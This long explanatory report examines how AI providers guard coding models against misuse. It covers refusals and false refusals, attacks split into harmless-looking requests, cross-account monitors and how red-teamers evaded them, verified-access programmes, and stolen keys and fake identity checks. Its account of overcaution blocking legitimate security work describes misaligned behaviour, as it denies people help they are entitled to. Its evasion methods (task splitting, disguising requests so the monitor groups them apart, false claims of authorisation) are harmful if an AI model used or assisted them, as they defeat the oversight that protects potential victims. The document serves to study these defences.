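To justify the friction, refusals also have to prevent misuse built from benign tasks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. The testers reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic found that 10 of them came from splitting the task into defensive or educational requests that its policy allows. Four of those 10 led to a working attack, and in each case a weaker model supplied the critical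 steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little, but it does not report testing this.

Fable 5.1's false refusals are therefore one of the downsides of protecting against people who ask for an attack fairly directly. To also stop attacks split into individually benign requests, Anthropic would have to block security fixes, explanations and small utilities that programmers ask for every day, which would raise the false refusal rate far above any of the current figures.

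## Whether a model should decide by intent or by content

Developers can adjust both how strict a model is and what it bases a refusal on. The model could consider what the user seems to want, what the request technically involves, or how much harm its answer could do. Some researchers think most of the decision shouldn't belong to the model.

Deciding by intent and deciding by content lead to different answers when security staff and attackers make the same request. For example, a user might ask a coding agent for a tool that tries many usernames and passwords on the login page of "our company's server". A company may want such a tool to find employees with weak passwords, or to check that the server locks an account after several wrong guesses. An attacker who wants to break in can make the request in the same words.

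### Judging the purpose from context

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting and choose the reply that would be the best policy towards all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to do harm. Claude can help with other requests even if most senders have bad motives, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

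This is much like the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, which compared the harm from one misuse with the harm from many false refusals. Context matters because it changes who is likely to have sent the request. Even an explanation that Claude can't verify does this, and a clear sign of ill intent can justify refusing something Claude would normally help with. Anthropic also wants Claude to give users the benefit of the doubt, and treats assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a fault.

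OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines that apply wherever the company deploys its models, including a commitment that nobody should use the models to facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance". Using the photograph program to track protesters would probably cross that line. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A model that writes a map display therefore usually has no way to tell that the rule applies.

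OpenAI mostly deals with this uncertainty by trusting the user. In an example from the spec's section "Assume best intentions", a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI's reason is partly about its own power. It writes that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI has since revised the spec, but the main changes listed for August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* concern matters such as teenagers and false premises, not misuse.

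The best argument for using context is that it can separate otherwise identical requests. A user who asks for the login tool while working on the company's own server software, with the server's settings open in the same project, is probably an employee. Someone who asks for it after complaining about a former partner's email account probably isn't testing a company's security. A person would notice the difference immediately, and it would be strange to bar a model from using it.

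Without such clues, a model following this approach would probably build the login tool, because many of the people who might ask for it are administrators or students, similar tools are freely available, and a reasonably well-run server can withstand repeated guessing. The model might also ask about permission, but the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied often got past such questions with one false sentence. Students in the cyber-defence competition were refused more often when they truthfully said they were authorised.

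A model may also have less context than it appears to. According to the Model Spec, when a business builds a product on an OpenAI model, the model can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the business. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI's software may drop part of the history, so a revealing early remark may be gone by the time the user asks for the last piece of a program.

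### Judging the technical content

Linder and colleagues leave the user's purpose out of the decision, because a request often gives no reliable sign of it. Security experts wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious requests and rated them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the ratings until they found no more obvious pairs. This left five dimensions:

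| Dimension | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | How much of the whole attack the model would carry out | None to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how serious the harm would be if the user were an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | A layperson's to an expert's |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve somebody's security | Negligible to essential |
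| Frequency among legitimate users | How often honest users make this request | Almost never to routinely |

Four requests about the same private program show how the contribution rating works. Checking the program for errors such as unused code contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common security weaknesses makes a minimal contribution, since an attacker would still have to work out how to exploit them. If the user also wants code that exploits the weaknesses, the model would make a meaningful contribution by doing the main technical work. If the user wants the model to find vulnerable systems online and run that code against them, it would carry out nearly the whole attack.

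Technical complexity counts both for and against helping. An answer that takes ten years' experience to write gives an unskilled attacker something they could not have produced, but it does the same for a small company without a security team. An answer anyone could find with a web search gives little to either.

#### From ratings to a decision

A developer combines the ratings in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in helping or refusing. Linder and colleagues give three example trees but don't recommend any of them. The strictest considers only offensive risk and defensive benefit, and allows a request if the risk is low and the benefit is at least moderate. They acknowledge that this policy would block many useful defensive requests. One request in the paper's table meets both conditions but is refused under this policy, so the intended cut-off may be higher.

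The other two policies use all five dimensions, and a single rating can change the result. In one pair of examples, both requests contribute meaningfully to an attack and have medium risk, fairly low complexity and significant defensive benefit. The middle policy allows the one that legitimate users make quite often and refuses the one they make rarely. The most lenient policy allows both, and the strictest refuses both.

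Rating requests by their risk and how common they are among legitimate users is more precise than sorting them by attack technique. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue uses the same category for making software start automatically on a Windows computer and on network equipment. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as lower in risk and much more common among legitimate users, since ordinary programs often start when somebody logs in. A policy based on their ratings could therefore allow the Windows request and refuse the network equipment one.

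The paper also gives evidence that current models need more consistent rules. Three leading models responded differently to the two requests because one had an openly malicious introduction, although both involved taking credentials and deleting the records that would reveal this. The models complied with the milder version, yet they refused to collect users' posts from websites that try to prevent scraping, which seems less harmful. Under a rule that ignored the introduction, both credential requests would have received the same response and probably been rated as worse than the scraping.

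#### What the ratings leave out

Linder and colleagues did not train a model on any of the policies, so nobody knows how many attacks or legitimate requests such a model would block. The ratings came from experts, who sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. Estimates of how often legitimate users make a request were especially subjective, because they depended on where each expert had worked. The researchers suggest instead using real traffic data, which the large developers have.

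The frequency rating also brings purpose back into the decision, because Linder and colleagues treat a request that honest users rarely make as a weak sign of bad intent. That is a judgement about the people who send such requests, much like the one in Anthropic's constitution, except that Anthropic also considers the individual user's explanation. The two approaches therefore differ less than their descriptions suggest.

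Linder and colleagues don't rate a login tool, but it might reasonably be rated as a meaningful contribution with medium risk, fairly low complexity and moderate defensive benefit, and as quite uncommon. One of their examples has the same ratings except for slightly higher complexity, and only the most lenient policy allows it. Under any of the three policies, the company's administrator and an intruder would get the same answer unless the technical content differed, such as by targeting what was clearly a test copy of the server. This keeps an intruder from getting help by lying about the tool's purpose, but it also means the administrator can't get help by explaining a legitimate one.

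If the user asks for the login tool in parts, each part gets a lower contribution rating than the whole. A function that records a server's replies contributes almost nothing to an attack by itself, and programmers routinely write such functions. Linder and colleagues therefore want other controls alongside their framework. Even the more cautious policies would probably allow the parts of the photograph program, since displaying a map doesn't involve attacking a computer.

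### Judging the answer

A model can also choose how much of an answer to give. OpenAI introduced a training method for this, *safe-completions*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned to classify a request as safe or unsafe and then either help fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach fails when the user's intent is unclear. They gave an older model, o3, two questions asking for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

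Under the new method, the model first studies examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. It then practises on many requests, and two scoring models rate each reply from 0 to 1. One gives a score *s* for how well the reply follows OpenAI's safety policy, and the other a score *h* for how much it helps the user. The model's reward is the product:

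reward = h × s

In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance that stays within the policy scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors it over both. Useful alternatives also count as helpful, so training encourages the model to offer one when it can't do what the user asked.

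OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity, which used to focus on whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The policy now prohibits *meaningful facilitation*, which means giving an answer that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, a model may describe in general terms how car thieves work but may not give a usable procedure. Intent still matters only when a user clearly states a harmful purpose, in which case the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

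#### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, with four answers to each. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. But the two models differ in more than their safety training. In a controlled experiment that changed only that training, the method improved safety on dual-use prompts but not on malicious ones overall, and it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. The 10-point gain on malicious prompts therefore probably came mostly from other improvements in GPT-5.

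The controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that the new method makes answers more helpful. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts. They judged 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% of those from refusal training. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of the pairs and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model that has learned to leave out operational detail may still leave out some of it when it makes a mistake.

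These tests scored each answer separately, so they provide no evidence about split tasks.

#### Partial answers in code

Leaving out detail works less well for software than for advice. General guidance on chemistry can satisfy a student, but an incomplete face matcher is useless to anyone who needs one. For the login tool, however, a model could suggest narrower ways to do what the company needs. An administrator can find weak passwords by comparing the scrambled passwords stored on the server with lists of leaked passwords, without trying any logins. Outsiders can't do this unless they have already stolen the stored passwords. The company can check that accounts lock properly by making only a few wrong guesses on one test account.

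Both alternatives probably serve the administrator better than the original tool, and they are of little use to an intruder. Anthropic's rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs has a similar effect. Such alternatives work only when the legitimate user has some access or information that an attacker lacks, so no narrower version of the photograph program would suit only the relief organisation.

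Users can also easily remove limits built into code. For example, if a tool stops after five guesses, a user can change that limit to five million.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. To make sure a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

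The same argument applies to the photograph program, since the user adds the photographs later. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this kind of misuse from jailbreaks, which developers may be able to fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but removed these after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still think that refusing to produce any nude images can be worthwhile, because this burdens legitimate users much less than refusing to write any emails would. Whether a blanket refusal makes sense therefore depends on how much people need what it blocks, and refusing to write web scrapers would be closer to refusing to write emails.

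They propose putting most defences where the attack would take effect. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think judging an account is much easier than judging one query. An account may have hundreds of queries to examine, and investigators can wait for an actual attack and use it as evidence of the user's purpose.

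Defences outside the model work well against the login tool. A server can slow down repeated guesses, lock accounts and require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. These measures work even if the attacker got the tool from an unrestricted model, so one more login tool adds little risk for a company that has them. But many organisations do not have them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model shift costs to the rest of society, and a small charity with an old server may be unable to pay for them.

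Victims of other harms can do almost nothing to defend themselves. Someone whose face appears in a public picture of a protest can't install a filter that stops a security service from running the photograph program. The best time to intervene may be earlier, when the user is asking a model to build or repair the program.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of these points but objects to a blanket rule against relying on the model. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that deciding which takes careful judgement. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is sometimes worth training models to refuse.

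Coding agents have weakened one premise of the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind a model that receives a short request and returns text. An agent may now read a whole project, run the program and examine its output, so it sometimes sees the equivalent of the page behind the link. For example, the attacker with the denial-of-service tool revealed the tool's purpose during debugging. The essay's argument still holds for users who keep the revealing part elsewhere, but many users don't do this.

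OpenAI also uses information from outside the conversation to decide which model a person may use. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests in an OpenAI test on subjects such as bypassing login checks. OpenAI offers the model only to security professionals it has vetted. It could therefore provide the login tool to a vetted tester and refuse it to a stranger who sent the same words, without relying on either model to infer who was honest.

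### Suspicion and wilful blindness

Judging people's purposes also raises moral objections. A model that looks for bad intent will sometimes treat an innocent person as a suspect, and the person may never find out why. OpenAI writes that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can challenge unfairness. A developer can publish a rule about technical content and apply it equally to everyone. Users have a much harder time challenging a model's impression of them, especially if the model gives a vaguer answer without mentioning that impression.

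That impression could also be biased. A model might react to a user's language, nationality, religion or clumsy English, even if its developer never meant it to. When misuse is rare, such broad facts about a group are almost worthless as evidence about a person. In an invented example, 2 in 10,000 users who write in one language misuse face-matching code, compared with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. The other 9,998 users of that language are innocent, so refusing them all would be unjust and a very inefficient way to prevent misuse.

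Such clues can also point to the wrong people. A relief organisation searching for earthquake victims in a repressive country would mention the same places, write in the same language and upload the same kind of face photos as that country's security service. A model that refused more requests connected to the country would mainly hurt the people who live there.

Guessing users' purposes more accurately would require more information about them, such as their jobs, locations and past conversations. Collecting it would affect every user's privacy, and the risk would be greater for some than for others. A dissident, for example, has good reason to fear a detailed record that a government might demand or steal.

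These objections are strong, but they don't justify ignoring purpose altogether. If a client told a human programmer that a database was for tracking protesters, most people would blame the programmer for finishing it, however ordinary the database was. Export law similarly forbids sellers from shutting out information that would normally reach them. A rule based only on technical content would shut out all information about purpose. If it allowed a request made without explanation, it would also have to allow the same request from someone who had just announced a theft.

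A better rule would give some kinds of evidence more weight than others. A claim of innocence is weak evidence because attackers benefit from making it. An admission of harmful intent is stronger because few people gain from making one falsely, although novelists and people making jokes will cause some false alarms. Evidence in the work itself can be stronger still. In the bulk-mail case, the project's files contradicted the operator's story, and the model could have used them without knowing the operator's background.

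OpenAI's policy already treats admissions this way, with a refusal when the user states a harmful purpose and a limited answer when the purpose is unclear. For the login tool, a model could help when the project's files fit the user's story and ask a question when they don't, such as when the address of "our company's server" belongs to a different company. It would have no reason to consider the user's nationality or writing style. An honest consultant could usually explain the address by showing the client's written permission. A liar could forge the permission, but that takes more effort than claiming the server belongs to their company.

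A drawback of refusing people because of what they reveal is that users learn to reveal less. Attackers who read about these rules will stop naming tables "protesters" and keep files that reveal their purpose on another machine. Some honest users will also stop explaining what they are working on and get less useful help.

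## Monitoring accounts and verifying users

Users who hide their purpose from a model still leave the provider some evidence. The provider can look at what an account does over several weeks, whether other accounts are sending related requests, and who opened the accounts.

### A monitor that groups requests across accounts

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a monitor for attacks whose parts arrive through different accounts. It groups requests by their content, so it can connect two accounts without knowing who owns either. Each new request goes through up to four steps:

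1. A standard monitor, which is a language model with safety instructions, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing group. It puts the request in the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
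4. If enough evidence has built up, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in the group and decides whether to allow it.

The last step happens when the new request is suspicious, though not enough to refuse outright, or when its group already contains several moderately suspicious requests from other accounts. For example, the system might add up a group's five highest scores and call the second model when the total passes 2. Five requests from different accounts, each scoring 0.45, would total 2.25 and trigger that call, although a standard monitor would probably have allowed all five.

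The monitor has to run while users wait, so it compares each request only with the group averages, not with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

Brown and colleagues built their own attack for the test. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, divided a hacking competition exercise into parts and gave them to separate GPT-5.2 agents as ordinary engineering work. The open model solved none of a set of hard exercises alone, but 36.7% to 40.0% of them with the agents' help. The monitor had access only to the information the agents had, which did not include the open model's plan.

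The researchers then mixed 50 of these attacks into records of ordinary coding and web sessions:

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |
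| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Both monitors used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the improvement came from the grouping. The standard monitor alone still caught more than half of the campaigns.

#### What the error rates mean

A false positive rate of 2.35% means blocking 23,500 of every million benign conversations. Checking each blocked conversation for five minutes would take almost 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. With 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, the grouping monitor would block 43,000 per million to catch 85% of campaigns, and the standard monitor would block 90,100. Neither rate seems acceptable for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

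Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. If there were 20 attack campaigns for every million benign conversations, and the monitor still caught 81.1% of the campaigns, it would stop about 16 of them and block roughly 1,450 benign conversations for each one it stopped. It would probably do worse, because its advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew.

The recall figures give the share of campaigns caught, and a campaign counts as caught once the monitor refuses one harmful request, even if it allowed all the others. Long campaigns therefore get caught partly by chance. A monitor that blocked 2.35% of conversations at random would have about a 21% chance of catching a campaign of 10 conversations.

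The refusal may also come late. In one comparison, the researchers' measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the grouping monitor. That reduction could help in a long attack on a company's network, but the program that finds people in public photographs needs only four functions, so it could be finished before either monitor led to a refusal.

The monitor would probably not connect those four functions anyway, because it relies on traces of the objective that the parts of an attack tend to share. A web scraper and a map display have almost nothing in common, so the monitor would group the scraper with other people's scrapers and the map with other people's maps, and neither group would look suspicious.

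#### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people with full access to the monitor's scores and groups spent two months attacking successive versions of it, making more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions. They found that an attacker could disguise related parts of a task enough for the system to put them in different groups. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a group's memory for too long and caused false positives. In response, the researchers let a request count towards several neighbouring groups and had the system remove duplicates and rank the rest by suspicion. They acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise requests can still complete part of a task.

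The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try a jailbreak on one account tend to reuse versions of it on the next. Retrying from a new account, which weakens many safeguards, therefore gives this monitor more evidence. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation stopped helping after about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words.

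### A monitor for parts that look unrelated

TwinGate, which Sun and colleagues published in April 2026, is designed to connect parts of a harmful project that have little in common. It assumes that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request, not even an IP address. Two models convert each request into embeddings. The researchers trained one on split tasks so that parts of the same project get similar embeddings even if their subjects differ. On its own, this model would also group requests from many innocent people who ask about related subjects. The system therefore uses the second model, which lacks this training and measures ordinary similarity, to avoid treating harmless requests as part of an attack.

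TwinGate had a recall of more than 76% on harmful projects that were not in its training data. When simulated attackers adapted to it, 18% of their attacks succeeded. The same models split both the harmful projects and about 250,000 harmless ones into requests, so TwinGate could not simply learn to recognise the style of a split request.

With a false positive rate below 0.2%, TwinGate would wrongly flag fewer than 2,000 in a million, less than a tenth of the 23,500 for the other monitor. But Brown and colleagues count a conversation as blocked if it contains at least one refusal, while TwinGate classifies each request separately. If its false positive rate is also per request, a conversation with ten requests could have almost a 2% chance of at least one false block, and the two monitors' false positive rates would be much closer.

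TwinGate's test drew its harmful projects mostly from standard collections of dangerous questions, so it involved much less software than the test with hacking exercises. A monitor trained the same way on coding projects might learn that scrapers and face matchers often belong together. But the proof about unlinkable requests would then apply, because most people who want a scraper have no connection to the people who want a face matcher.

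### What providers keep and review

Providers have more evidence than either monitor used, including payments and the timing of requests, and they can investigate after a conversation has ended. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic used both automated safeguards and human investigators to find the 832 accounts in their study. The company now directs higher-risk dual-use work to its verification programme.

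Their study also suggests which behaviour to look for. The accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a network averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. No other technique was as good a marker of a high score.

After stopping an operation, Anthropic shares technical details with governments and other companies when it considers this appropriate. These details can help another provider recognise an attacker who has moved to its service, which the provider could not do from its own records alone.

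Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and its *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. Misuse did not necessarily rise eightfold, because Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts in countries it doesn't serve and for other breaches of its terms, and a single operator can open thousands of accounts.

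#### How long the records last

A provider can connect requests over time only if it keeps them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a 30-day retention rule meant to catch, for example, someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request to get past a safeguard.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read these records. A small group of approved reviewers can look at a conversation under controlled conditions, for example after software flags it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless software has flagged them or the law requires keeping them.

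Keeping requests for a month gives a provider enough time to study a fast attack but not a slow one. If a user asked for the scraper in January and the map in March, and nothing flagged the first request, the provider might have deleted it before the second arrived.

#### Customers who do not want their data kept

Many companies have contracts or legal duties that make it difficult to let a provider store their data. In August 2026, the two leading developers seemed to disagree about how to handle this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day rule with OpenAI's plan to serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data. Both companies have since moved towards storing the records where the customer controls them and having software search them.

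In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock it. Software looks for patterns across related interactions. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the suspected activity and can use this to decide on enforcement, but its staff do not see the content.

In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, software analyses a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. It sends any findings directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic says that many customers, especially in regulated industries, asked for this because the law restricts who may see their information.

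This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief. It would be a weaker safeguard if the customer were building a surveillance system, since the people reviewing the flags might be responsible for the flagged activity. Searching each customer's records separately would also make it harder to link the parts of an attack spread over several customers.

Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers who have a temporary exception to its retention rule, and it can withdraw the exception in response to misuse.

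OpenAI can also end a customer's exemption from data retention if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. The company promises to tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but also gives anyone misusing the service time to react.

### Programmes for verified users

Verified access relies instead on customers who volunteer to be checked. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's programme for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI added two tiers under the name Daybreak in August, when many defenders were meeting high refusal rates. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October, as its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

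| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Authorised security tests, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid plans | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities |
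| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, developing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |

#### What the companies check

OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. The person who fills in the business application must also show government-issued identification. The organisation promises that its answers are true and that it will use the models only for authorised security work. Under OpenAI's terms, giving false information is a serious breach of contract, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply.

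An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, a company with its own testers must name the team's leader and prove that it has a security programme. It must also give evidence of the team's skill, such as certifications, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. A testing firm can usually qualify with a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one can show that it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.

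Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation for the highest tier of access. This is AI providers' closest equivalent to an export licence application, although it covers an organisation's overall access rather than a single sale.

These checks have the same weakness as the ones exporters make on their customers. They can show that a testing firm exists and has competent staff, but not what an employee will later do with a particular answer. When a company confirms that a system's owner has approved each test, Anthropic mostly relies on the company's word.

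#### What approval unlocks

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for the internal test on which GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for the Red tier, completed 95.0% of requests. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and would have completed 2.0% for a user with Blue access. Blue access removes the classifiers around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. The test covers advanced attack techniques, so it is a poor guide to how much Blue access helps with everyday work such as analysing malware.

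Blue does even less for OpenAI's newest models. At the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol still had their standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Red reduced the models' refusals. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an approved user also has to turn them on. This is a sensible precaution, since a security tester spends much of the day on work that doesn't require them.

Anthropic offers more to individuals. Its Defense tier includes the Mythos models, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Approved users at every tier may still have some requests blocked by mistake, and the programme does not change the company's biology safeguards. Anthropic prohibits some activities for everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request that states a malicious purpose.

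#### What stays under watch

Verified users get fewer refusals but no less monitoring. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's approval does not exempt users from data retention, and organisations that have an exemption must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber, the company's most restricted security model.

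Both companies also try to keep the access from spreading. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling it or building it into products for others. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients. Customers in its Defense tier must replace their API keys, the passwords software uses to reach the models, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will no longer be allowed to use long-lived keys.

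Verified access helps against an attack split into separate coding tasks only if the provider refuses some of those tasks to unverified users. If a task looks like offensive security work, the provider can limit it to verified users, such as professional testers. But anyone can ask for a web scraper or a map display without approval, and requiring approval would mean checking the identity of nearly every programmer who uses the service.

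### Ways around both

#### Stolen keys and resellers

An account's history is misleading if somebody else is using the account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking attacker searched public software for API keys that companies had exposed by mistake, then used only those keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The attacker's requests were mixed with the owners' normal traffic. In another case in Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks.

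Someone who steals an established company's key also gets the trust the company has earned. Monitoring can still reveal a sudden change in what the account does, which is one of Anthropic's main arguments for keeping records. The seven-day limit on keys also helps, since a thief could not have used a key for three weeks if it had expired after one. However, a thief who still had access to the company's systems could steal the next key.

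Verified accounts are especially attractive to thieves. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through companies that test or resell AI, and through trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

Resellers can send many people's requests through one account, so the provider sees the four parts of the photograph program among hundreds of unrelated requests. If it bans the account, innocent buyers also lose access. Some resellers also steal from their customers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to another company's model. It also installed software that stole the buyers' real Anthropic credentials, which it sold to other resellers.

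#### New accounts and false identities

Anyone who loses an account can open another. Identity checks make this harder, but criminals can get around them. One group in Anthropic's report used automation to pass identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, then saved the approved accounts for later. It also built fake verification pages that passed a victim's details to the real service, so the victim completed a genuine check and the criminals took over the approved session.

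Those attacks were not aimed at AI providers, but a trusted-access programme that relied only on a photograph and a document might be vulnerable to similar ones. OpenAI has therefore required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys since September, and Anthropic is introducing sign-in methods that resist fake websites. These measures protect an honest user's account from thieves but don't stop an approved user from misusing it.

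#### Models without accounts

Account monitoring and user verification don't work for a model that someone runs on a private machine, because there is no account to watch or ban. Monitoring accounts on a guarded model can reduce the help an attacker gets from AI only while the attacker's open model can't do some of the coding tasks on its own.

### What monitoring and verification cost users

#### Privacy

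Searching for patterns across requests requires keeping the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Private processing reduces this problem, but mainly for large organisations. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers while designing its system, including a quarter of the hundred largest US companies. Its new retention rule did not affect users on its consumer plans, because it was already keeping their conversations.

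A bank can therefore keep its records in its own cloud and have its own staff review any flags. A volunteer for a relief organisation using a personal subscription has neither option, although photographs of missing people may be as sensitive as a bank's files.

#### Independent researchers

Someone who works alone can join only the lowest tier of either programme. For advanced vulnerability research with OpenAI, that could mean using a model that completes 2% of requests instead of one that completes 95%. A solo researcher may be as skilled as a company's team, but a company has a registration number and contracts that the provider can check, and more to lose if an employee breaks the rules. These are understandable reasons to restrict the strongest tools to organisations, but the restriction favours established firms regardless of how honest they are.

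Anthropic's terms are less strict for individuals, because its Defense tier covers confirming vulnerabilities as well as analysing malware. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven. Its target for the Red Team tier is two weeks, but it was missing that target in December because of high demand.

Identity checks also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher who investigates a government's spyware from inside that country. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both are reasonable signs of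 risk, but an honest security firm in a repressive country cannot change its legal environment.

#### Wrongful bans

Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. The reversals were 0.12% of all bans in that period. At least that share of bans were mistaken, and the true share may be higher because most banned users never appealed. If at least the same share of the 11.4 million bans in early 2026 were mistaken, more than 13,000 people or organisations would have been wrongly banned.

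A consumer whom Anthropic bans for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export data or appeal. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, staff cannot see the content behind a flag, so a business customer that wants to explain itself may have to share some of the material it wanted to keep private.

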